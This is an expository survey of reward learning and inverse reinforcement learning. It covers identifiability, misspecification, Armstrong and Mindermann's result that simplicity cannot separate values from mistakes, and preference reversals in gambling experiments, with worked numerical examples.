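Watching the same person in a second environment can replace such assumptions. On ordinary days, the person's choices show that the ride plus the beach is worth 7 more than leaving. On days when they know the train will turn back, their choices show the value of the ride alone minus the value of leaving. This difference is −3 under reward 1, so they board about 5 per cent of the time, and 2 under reward 2, so they board about 88 per cent of the time. Subtracting it from 7 gives the value of the beach, which is 10 under reward 1 and 5 under reward 2. The rewards are then known except for a constant that could be added to both "go" and "leave" without changing any choice on either kind of day.

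Observing people with different discount rates can also distinguish the two rewards. Suppose another person has the same tastes but gives the next step only half the weight of the present one. Going then beats leaving by 2 under reward 1 and by 4.5 under reward 2, so this person would go about 88 per cent of the time in the first case and about 99 per cent in the second.

Cao and colleagues give a general condition. A wrong reward function can survive both sets of observations only if it differs from the true one by potential shaping in both environments at once. The two potentials may differ, but they have to change every reward by the same amount. Write *P* and *γ* for the first environment and *P̃* and *γ̃* for the second. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if

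*w*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *w*(*s*′) = *w̃*(*s*) − *γ̃* Σ *P̃*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *w̃*(*s*′)

can hold for all situations and actions only when *w* or *w̃* is constant. In that case, the two policies determine the reward function up to an added constant, if any reward function fits both. Seeing the same environment twice with the same discount rate fails the condition, because any *w* then solves the equation with *w̃* = *w*. The condition tends to hold when the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

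Environments that differ only slightly can meet the condition and still be of little practical use. If the train turns back on one day in a hundred and the person doesn't know in advance which day, going is worth 6.9 more than leaving under reward 1 and 6.95 more under reward 2. The person would leave once in 993 visits under reward 1 and once in 1,044 under reward 2, and it would take more than a million visits to tell these rates apart. A later section covers learners that can choose the environments and so could look for more revealing ones.

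A known deadline can also help identify the reward. On the last step before it, the person has no further choices to plan for, so their behaviour reveals differences in immediate reward. Their behaviour on earlier steps also reflects future rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that this change in behaviour can determine a reward function that stays the same over time, up to a constant, if the reward at the deadline is known. The result requires that the person can reach every situation from the starting point in the same number of steps, and that different sequences of actions divide the person's time between situations in sufficiently varied ways.

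All of these methods assume that the reward function is the same in both sets of observations. If the second person likes trains more than the first, or if the same person likes them more in winter, the calculation can attribute the difference to the beach.

### When the ambiguity matters

Rewards 1 and 2 recommend the same action while the line is open, so a system that only books ordinary trips doesn't need to know which is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this idea precise. Let *f*(*R*) be the unlimited data that a reward function *R* would produce, and let *g*(*R*) be whatever we want to compute from it, such as a policy. The data are good enough for that use if

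*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂)

for every pair of reward functions. The same data can therefore be enough for one use and too little for another.

By this test, many kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment they came from, including noisy behaviour and noisy comparisons of clips. Optimal behaviour is also enough if the person sometimes takes every optimal action. This assumption rules out zero rewards, since a person indifferent between all actions would sometimes take each of them. Comparisons without errors can fail, as they did for the gamble in the previous section.

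Noisy comparisons can also reveal more than behaviour does. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine the reward for every possible step if the person compares clips of all lengths, including a single step with an empty clip. A question about the train ride alone, without the beach, would distinguish reward 1 from reward 2, but the person never faces that choice on an ordinary Saturday.

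Using the learned reward function in a new environment is much riskier, especially if rewards can depend on what happens after an action. Suppose a train is late 10 per cent of the time and taking it is worth 5 on average. Punctual and late journeys might both be worth 5, or a punctual journey might be worth 6 and a late one −4. The person behaves the same way in both cases. If the train starts to run late half the time, its average value stays at 5 in the first case but falls to 1 in the second, and a person who could have 3 by staying at home should stop taking it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, then for any average value we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour and gives the action that value. The proof allows rewards of any size, so a credible limit on how bad a late train can be would reduce the problem.

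*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies a similar standard to games. The learner has to find a reward function that leads to roughly the same best responses, rather than the exact reward function. Even this can be impossible if the learner sees the players follow only one pair of policies.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Skalse and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, but a system may have to act even when the answer is no. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how large an error the ambiguity could cause. In its example, a person who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. They may always drive fast, or they may speed only when late. If a learner picks one explanation to predict their speed when they aren't late, it could be wrong by 50 km/h, but if it predicts 75 km/h, it will be wrong by at most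 25.

In general, Lazzati and Metelli choose the output *x* that minimises

max *L*(*r*, *x*),

where *L*(*r*, *x*) is the loss from using *x* if *r* is the true reward function, and the maximum covers every reward function that fits the data. The best choice may be one that the learner knows to be false, as 75 km/h is in the example. It also depends on the loss. A midpoint is a sensible prediction if larger errors are proportionally worse, but a car that drove at 75 would break the speed limit.

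When the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, this approach can at most halve the worst error, but it can do better for planning. Suppose only reward 1 and zero rewards fit the data. A learner that picked zero might leave the station, which would result in a loss of 7 if reward 1 were true. Planning with reward 1 results in no loss in either case.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), a revision of the same work that appeared at a conference in 2026, includes a small simulation of a person called Alice, who values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner estimates how much she prefers always steering right on a road to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the reward functions that fit the feedback give differences between −0.62 and 1.02. The learner reports the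 midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas picking one of these reward functions arbitrarily could give an error of 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't show which way of steering Alice prefers. The error bound is as useful as the estimate because it shows that the learner needs more feedback.

Guarding against the worst case can be too cautious. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli instead maximise the average result over the remaining reward functions. Because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of individual rewards, this is the same as planning with the average reward function, which they call the centroid.

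Weights that look neutral may still bias an average. Suppose that there are two things to do at the coast, and that each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Before the learner has seen any trips, going is already more likely to be optimal than leaving, because the larger of two such random numbers tends to be positive. Lazzati and Metelli correct for this by making every policy that the person might demonstrate equally likely, and derive a formula for the resulting centroid.

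This correction balances the weights between policies, but the choice on the damaged line depends on the weights of two reward functions that share a policy. If rewards 1 and 2 have equal weight, the average reward is 2.5 for the ride and 3 for leaving, so the system should leave. It should take the ride only if reward 2 has more than 60 per cent of the weight. Observing more ordinary trips can't change the relative weights, because both reward functions predict those trips equally well.

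## Observing a person whose mistakes are unknown

The results in the previous section assume that the person plans optimally or makes random errors of a kind that the learner can model. But many real mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a woman on a diet might eat cake every evening and wish she didn't. A learner that models mistakes as occasional random errors will become more and more certain that she wants cake.

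A learner that doesn't know how a person errs has to infer two things at once. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call them the planner and the reward function. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and habits. A person with the reward function *R* follows the policy

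π = *p*(*R*).

The learner sees only π. Every pair of planner and reward function that produces π is a possible explanation of what the person does.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Suppose the dieter eats cake whenever someone offers it. At least three simple explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | Planner | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants cake and acts well | 1 | 0 | picks the action with the highest immediate reward | (*g*, *B*) |
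| She wants to avoid cake and acts perversely | −1 | 0 | picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | (−*g*, −*B*) |
| She wants nothing and acts from habit | 0 | 0 | eats cake whatever the rewards are | (*h*, 0) |

Armstrong and Mindermann construct these pairs for any policy and call them degenerate. *B* is the reward function from the previous section that rewards whatever the person does. The greedy planner *g* maximises immediate reward, and −*g* minimises it. The habit planner *h* returns the person's actual policy for every reward function.

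The dieter's friends would probably prefer a fourth explanation, that she wants to lose weight but gives in when a slice is in front of her. They might point out that she takes a longer route home to avoid the bakery. But the detour is also part of her policy, and every explanation in the table can be extended to cover it. She may like both long walks and cake, she may hate both, or the detour may be another habit.

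Even a complete description of a person's behaviour doesn't determine their reward function. A planner turns a reward function into a policy. For any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so *p*(*R*) = π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward function. The behaviour doesn't determine the planner either, because any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

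Refusing to count a rule that ignores rewards as a planner doesn't help, because another planner could return π for *R* and the best possible policy for every other reward function.

In the previous section, a second environment could separate reward functions that tied in the first. That doesn't work when the person's mistakes are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing new by observing the person in a second environment.

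When two physical theories make the same predictions, an engineer can use whichever is more convenient. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The explanations of the dieter's behaviour also make the same predictions, but one would lead a system that tries to satisfy her to buy cake, and another would lead it to hide the cake.

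### How much the ambiguity could cost

Suppose a system decides on each of ten evenings whether to serve the dieter cake. If she wants cake, an evening with cake is worth 1 and an evening without it is worth 0. If she wants to avoid cake, the values are reversed. A system that serves cake on *k* evenings loses 10 − *k* if she wants cake and *k* if she doesn't. The two losses add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. Never serving cake isn't a safe default, because it loses 10 if she wants cake.

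*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the general result for agents whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a household robot that gets the maximum reading in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every hypothesis about the true rewards and the sensor's faults, there is another in which each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the faults change so that the readings stay exactly the same. Whatever the agent does for *t* steps, its true total rewards under the two hypotheses add up to *t*, so it can't do well under both. An agent's regret is its shortfall from the best policy, and its worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

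Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to a biased planner, which distorts the evidence about a person's reward function the way a faulty sensor would. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reaches the same figure of one half for a system that knows only that the true reward function belongs to a sufficiently varied set.

The bound holds only if the learner treats every reward function and every distortion as possible. Everitt and colleagues don't find it surprising, because what the agent observes then has no connection with the true reward. It is also a worst case. A system that was 95 per cent sure that the dieter wants to avoid cake could serve none and expect to lose only 0.5 over the ten evenings. However, it couldn't get that confidence from her behaviour alone. To calculate how strongly a policy supports a reward function, the learner uses

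*P*(π | *R*) = Σ *P*(π | *R*, *p*) · *P*(*p*),

where the sum runs over planners. The calculation can't start until something supplies *P*(*p*), the probability of each planner before any observation.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. A learner could similarly give more weight to simpler pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair.

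A program that outputs an explanation of the dieter's behaviour, *p* and *R*, needs only one more instruction, to apply *p* to *R*, to output her policy π. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Conversely, a program for π needs only a few more instructions to output a degenerate pair. For the habit explanation, these amount to "follow π whatever the rewards" and "all rewards are zero". If such conversions never add more than *c* bits, each degenerate pair is within *c* bits of the shortest explanation.

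A similar argument applies to the explanation that her friends prefer, which can be written (*p*, *R*). Negating both parts gives (−*p*, −*R*). The planner −*p* reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what *p* would do, so the new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour. Under this explanation, she wants to gain weight but plans as if she wanted to lose it. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes what she wants from its opposite.

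Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the friends' explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. Their support is mostly informal. A sensible account of someone's mistakes has to specify how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that treats this as a bias has to include its size for each product, whereas the habit explanation includes only what people paid. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people have tried and failed for centuries to find a simple theory of human rationality.

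The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages changes the length by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the friends' explanation and every other explanation takes millions of characters. The simplest explanation would then be the right one, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call their claims semi-formal. They assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which the conversions above are short, and rely on intuition to judge what counts as short enough.

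Even when two explanations have comparable complexity, the constant by which they differ can matter a lot, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the unreversed explanation starts out about a thousand times as likely as its reversal. But those odds come from the programming language, so they would be the same for a woman who really did want to gain weight.

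In a published review, a NIPS reviewer made a related complaint about the submitted version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). The reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constants and thought that the no-free-lunch theorem added little to the one by Everitt and colleagues, but regarded the finding that simplicity is not enough to infer preferences as the paper's main contribution and expected it to survive a more rigorous treatment.

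Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to make the idea work. If slow programs count as complex, the habit explanation still does well, because it runs as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a learner could then explain half of the dieter's situations by habit and the other half by the reward function *B*. This would spread the complexity between the two parts without making the explanation more sensible.

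### Whether normative assumptions are avoidable

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation. They compare this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. There are several ways to resist their conclusion.

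The learner could ask the dieter, who might say that she wants to stop eating cake. But saying so is another action, and therefore part of her policy. She may want cake and also want to seem disciplined. To use her answer, the learner has to assume that what she says is a better guide to her values than what she eats. That is often sensible, but it is a normative assumption. The learner may also have to decide which of her statements to believe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and in which people overlooked their own biases. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice in a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

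Another reply is that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. A comment on the *Strong implication* post describes someone who drinks coffee every morning but may not really want to, because they can't wake up without it. A learner could similarly decide that people want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, since they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it. Most of us find the coffee story plausible and the heroin one absurd. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't get from watching behaviour.

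A learner could adopt those assumptions by studying many human judgments about what counts as a mistake. This may well be the most practical approach, and nobody would have to write the assumptions down. The learner's designers would still have to decide that such judgments reveal what the person wants, and whose judgments to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

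A stronger reply is to look inside the person, because the theorem covers only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even better. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. The two explanations involve different calculations but lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence.

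This evidence can distinguish between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. But we can read Alice's motive from the code only if we know that a variable called "probability of winning" represents that probability, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. The dieter is a harder case, because even if a scan found one process that drives her towards cake and another that represents her plan to lose weight, someone would still have to say which is her value and which is an obstacle to it.

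Experimenters can also set the rewards themselves, as Knox and colleagues did when they told people what each outcome of a delivery game was worth. When the reward function is known, a person's moves reveal something about their planner, including how they err. But the learner has to assume that participants adopted the rewards they were given, and that they make the same kinds of mistake when their own values are at stake. The second assumption is especially doubtful for the dieter, whose trouble with cake may not show up in a delivery game.

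All of these replies require a normative assumption. But some of the assumptions are much easier to accept than others, and a few weak ones can be enough to learn a good deal about a person's preferences.

### Decisions under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing which answer is right. Its main example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a patient who isn't having one has a loss of *c*, and failing to treat a patient who is having one has a loss of 1 − *c*. The learner's task is to infer *c*, which shows how the doctor weighs the two errors.

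If the probability of a heart attack is *q*, treating has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*c*, and not treating has an expected cost of *q*(1 − *c*). Treating is at least as good exactly when

*q* ≥ *c*.

So a doctor who treats patients with a 25 per cent risk but not those with a 15 per cent risk has a *c* between 0.15 and 0.25. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner can find *c* to within *ε*, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, from

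log(2/*δ*) / (*d* · *ε*)

decisions, where *d* measures how common patients with risks close to *c* are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *d* is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence.

The method fails completely without uncertainty. If every patient is either obviously having a heart attack or obviously not, all doctors with *c* between 0 and 1 make the same decisions. Hard cases are informative because the doctor must risk one error or the other.

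The same approach works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and ignores the electrocardiogram. She treats a patient whose risk is 5 per cent on all the evidence but 60 per cent on those two measurements alone. She sends home another whose risk is 50 per cent on all the evidence but 20 per cent on the two measurements. No value of *c* fits both decisions if she uses all the evidence, but values between 0.2 and 0.6 do if she uses only the two measurements. If the learner is given which evidence a doctor ignores, it needs about as many decisions as it would for a perfect doctor. Otherwise, it can still find *c* under some further conditions, but the number of decisions it needs grows with 1/*ε*² rather than 1/*ε*.

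This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model makes several assumptions about what counts as a mistake. It assumes that the doctor would always rather be right than wrong, which excludes a malicious doctor who keeps helping patients by accident. It also treats ignoring the electrocardiogram as a mistake rather than a preference for quick decisions. A vaguer assumption wouldn't be enough, since Laidlaw and Russell show that if the learner knows only that a doctor's expected cost is close to the minimum, even an unlimited number of decisions doesn't determine *c*.

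The model also requires the doctor to judge probabilities correctly, given the evidence she uses, and to minimise expected cost. Suppose her true *c* is 0.2 but she treats a 10 per cent risk as if it were 20 per cent. She will start treating patients at 10 per cent, and the learner will estimate *c* as 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating *c* separately for patients with and without insurance, to test whether a doctor treats both groups fairly. If the estimates differ, the doctor may value the groups differently, or she may misjudge the risk in one of them.

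### A person who is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. Someone who has just moved to a city may try the train, the tram and the bus before settling on a way to get to work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person, who doesn't yet know which option they like best.

In the weaker model, the person's average regret per trip shrinks towards zero. They can make any mistakes at the beginning, as long as mistakes become rare enough. The learner can then identify the best option by always guessing the one the person chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret of these guesses is at most 1 more than the person's own, so their average regret also shrinks towards zero. The method extends to environments with many situations, where the learner remembers the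 person's last choice in each.

The learner can't work out the rest of the reward function in this way. Suppose the newcomer takes the train every day from the first. They have no regret if the train is worth 1 and the other two options are worth 0, but they also have none if all three are equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards, however long the learner watches. If the train line closed, a booking system would have no way to determine whether the tram was just as good or worthless.

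The learner can infer more if the person keeps making some errors of a known kind. In the stronger model, the person chooses according to the logistic formula from the previous section, applied to their current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth. Suppose the person takes the train on 67 per cent of days in the long run, the tram on 24 per cent and the bus on 9 per cent. With a noise level of 1, the train is then worth about 1 more than the tram, and the tram about 1 more than the bus. The learner can count every trip since the first day, because the early ones make up an ever smaller share of the total. When actions also affect later situations, this method recovers the long-run value of each action, so it still can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping.

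Both models assume that mistakes fade and that whatever remains reflects the person's values. This is plausible for a commuter comparing trains and trams, but it implies that a dieter's twenty-year habit of eating cake every evening reflects her values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the logistic model is unrealistic about people's limited abilities, since a person could follow it perfectly only by knowing the exact value of every option.

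### When the response model is slightly wrong

Any usable response model will be wrong about real people in some respects. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the standard models are safe. If the learner assumes that people are perfectly optimal, no error in that assumption is safe. If it assumes the logistic model instead, it still finds the right optimal policies for anyone who, in each situation, takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A dieter who wants to refuse cake and gives in on one evening in three meets this condition. If she gives in on two evenings in three, the learner infers that she prefers to eat the cake.

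Ranking all policies correctly is more demanding than finding the best ones. It requires the logistic model to be right about everything except the noise level.

Neither model can guarantee the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the person's discount rate or about where actions lead. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. They prove that any error about the discount rate or about where actions lead, however small, rules out a guarantee of a distance below 0.5. This disproved their presumption from two years earlier that a small error of this kind would do little harm.

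The trip to the coast shows how this can happen. Suppose the train ride is worth 0, the beach 10 and going home 3, and the person's discount factor is 0.9 per step. Going to the coast is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 6 more than going home. Given the noise level, a learner can infer this gap of 6 from how often the person goes to the coast. But if the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, rewards of −901 for the ride, 1,000 for the beach and 3 for going home also fit, because 0.91 × 1,000 − 901 = 9. With the true factor of 0.9, these rewards make the trip worth −1, so a system that planned with them would send the person home.

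This failure happens only when enormous rewards almost cancel out. If the learner knew that the beach was worth between −20 and 20, an error of 0.01 in the discount rate could shift the comparison by at most 0.2, far too little to reverse a gap of 6. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true one stays in the set. Their theorems therefore show that a roughly correct response model doesn't guarantee a roughly correct reward function, but not that inferences from behaviour usually go badly wrong. Published estimates of how much people discount the future do, however, cover a fairly wide range.

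Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious by the same measure. Under the logistic model with a noise level of 1, someone who values the coast at 0.01 more than home goes there 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference goes 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point could make the learner mistake one for the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every response model in which behaviour varies continuously with rewards has this weakness if the learner allows a wide enough range of reward functions. Their measure ignores how strong preferences are, so this mistake is a nearly maximal error even though the wrong choice would leave either person only 0.01 worse off. The mistake is more serious if the learner has also misjudged the noise level, because the person's preference may then be much stronger than it appears.

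## Preferences that depend on how the question is asked

The response models so far assume that people have values before anyone asks about them, and that their answers reflect those values, perhaps with errors. Experiments with gambles cast doubt on this, because people can give opposite answers when asked in two reasonable ways which of two bets they value more.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

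In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later, they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Many people chose the safer bet but gave the riskier one a higher price, although someone who values one bet more should both choose it and price it higher.

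| Participants | Price they gave | Chose the safer bet: how often they priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet: how often they priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets | lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets | highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real bets | lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed in this way every time they had chosen the safer bet. They rated the strength of their preference for the safer bet at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, whether or not their prices later contradicted it, so they don't seem to have been indifferent.

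The students with real bets had a reason to name honest prices, because the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet and bought the bet if the offer was at least as high as the student's price. A student who asked 550 points for a bet worth 400 to them would miss an offer of 500. Collins and James (2015) note that most studies of these reversals compare such prices with direct choices.

Perhaps people have one ranking and sometimes slip. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a person truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p*, and makes errors at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Write *a* for the share of cases in which both answers favour the safer bet, *d* for the share in which both favour the riskier one, and *b* and *c* for the two kinds of reversal. Then

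*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)).

In the first experiment, *a* was 0.085, *b* 0.425, *c* 0.031 and *d* 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of *p* fits. This rules out only errors that are equally likely whichever bet the person prefers. Collins and James argue that random choice, combined with an effect of the method, still explains part of the pattern.

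The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit preference reversals. According to Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, they listed thirteen objections, including the worry that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment. The reversals persisted even after they added incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the questions and ran the study themselves.

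These preference reversals also occurred among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, as Lichtenstein and Slovic describe in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. For one pair of bets, people chose each bet about equally often, but Slovic reports that 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

### More data make the conflict clearer

Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student about these two bets, which have average payoffs of about 386 and 385 points.

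| | Safer bet | Riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 35 in 36, for 400 points | 11 in 36, for 1,600 points |
| Otherwise | lose 100 points | lose 150 points |
| Times he chose it | 3 out of 3 | 0 out of 3 |
| His three selling prices | 400, 400, 400 | 500, 650, 550 |

Suppose a man consistently chooses the safer of two bets but puts a higher price on the riskier one. Another thousand choices and another thousand prices might make a learner almost certain of both rankings, but they wouldn't show which one represents his values. If the learner treated all the answers as noisy reports of a single ranking, its conclusion would depend on which question it had asked more often. With equal numbers of both, it would give the bets equal rewards and predict that he chooses between them at random, when in fact he consistently chooses the safer one.

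Acting on both rankings could also cost him money, through what economists call a money pump. Someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and then buy the safer one from him for 400. He would end up with no bets and 150 fewer points, and the same trades could be repeated.

### Learning values or defining them

Armstrong's post *Learning values, or defining them?* (2017) contrasts two questions that seem hard to settle. The first is whether there is a teapot in space between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has looked carefully enough to be sure, but we think the question has an answer that a probe would find rather than create. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England, in which Maradona scored with his hand and the referee allowed the goal. We already know everything relevant about the match, so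 the answer depends on whether "won" means won officially or won within the rules.

Armstrong argues that research on value learning often treats a definition of people's values as an estimate of them. Researchers may claim that people have a true reward function *R* and that a procedure *P* estimates it, when they have only proposed *P* as a definition of those values. Someone who believes in *R* will respond to strange results by trying to make *P* more accurate, and is less likely to ask whether *P* was a good definition.

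There is some evidence that researchers leave this question open. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. They collected the papers by following citations from four well-known works, three of them central to RLHF, so the sample probably has a larger share of preference-based work than the field as a whole.

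The student's two bets fit the football case well, since we could know every choice and price he would ever give and still disagree about which bet he values more. But a learner can still have something to discover. If we define his values by what he would choose after seeing both bets three times, there is a fact about that choice, and a learner with too little data can get it wrong, just as a newspaper can misreport the official score of a match.

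The experiments also used bets with nearly equal average payoffs. They don't suggest that the student would ask more for the safer bet if its prize fell from 400 points to 100. When every sensible method gives the same ranking, the simplest explanation is that the person has a preference and the methods detect it. So Armstrong's argument is convincing for some comparisons, but the reversals don't show that it applies to everything a person values.

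Armstrong goes further, arguing that we should focus on *P* even if *R* exists, because nobody has a satisfactory definition of *R* and it is hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined. But people built better thermometers before physics had a satisfactory definition of temperature, partly by checking whether different instruments agreed. Whether something similar could work for values depends on whether some ways of asking are better than others.

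### Whether one method is more accurate

Some methods of eliciting preferences are plainly bad. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and get the treats from the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. They end up with two, but nobody would conclude that they want fewer treats.

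Prices for bets may mislead in a similar way. Slovic reports that only 10 per cent of the reversals he studied with Tversky and Kahneman in *The causes of preference reversal* came from circular preferences. In nearly two-thirds, people had overpriced the riskier bet, meaning that they would rather have had the price they named than the bet.

A likely reason is that a price and a prize are both amounts of money. When people price an attractive bet, they seem to start from the prize and reduce it too little for the odds. One student defended his price by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the interviewer pointed out that his chance of winning was much lower than that, he admitted that he hadn't been thinking of the odds. If this explanation is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. Slovic describes an experiment in which reversals fell from 41 to 24 per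 cent when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two.

The same explanation predicts reversals even when no gamble is involved. When Tversky and colleagues offered people either $1,600 in 18 months or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent chose the earlier payment. But when asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75 per cent named a higher sum for the later one.

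Choices aren't necessarily more trustworthy than prices. Slovic warns that calling a bet overpriced only compares its price with a choice, and doesn't show that the choice reveals the true preference. In the experiment with buying prices, which covered 49 pairs of bets, people chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the riskier one had the larger possible loss, and 34 per cent when it had the smaller. The size of the loss had no such effect on prices, while the size of the prize affected prices but not choices. Since the bets in each pair had equal average payoffs, neither pattern is clearly a mistake.

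Practice can also remove reversals. Slovic cites two studies that eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A person can avoid the penalties by changing either their choices or their prices, so becoming consistent doesn't show that they have reached the right ranking. The experience might have helped people express a stable preference they already had, but Slovic favours the view that people often construct a preference while answering, in which case there may be no earlier ranking for practice to uncover.

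### Keeping only the comparisons that never reverse

A learner could also decline to rank the two bets. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a ranking for people whose choices depend on circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. Roughly, *x* ranks above *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. If they choose *x* over *y* in some circumstances and *y* over *x* in others, the two are unranked.

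Suppose the student would take 700 points over either bet, however we asked. Suppose also that we treat pricing one bet above the other as choosing it under different circumstances. Then 700 points ranks above both bets, and neither bet ranks above the other. The money pump no longer works on a system that acts for him, because swapping the riskier bet for the safer one no longer counts as an improvement.

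This ranking can't be circular. Suppose *x* ranked above *y*, *y* above *z*, and *z* above *x*. If we offered someone all three, the presence of *x* would rule out choosing *y*, *y* would rule out *z*, and *z* would rule out *x*. They would have to choose nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. They also show that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without sometimes contradicting what people choose.

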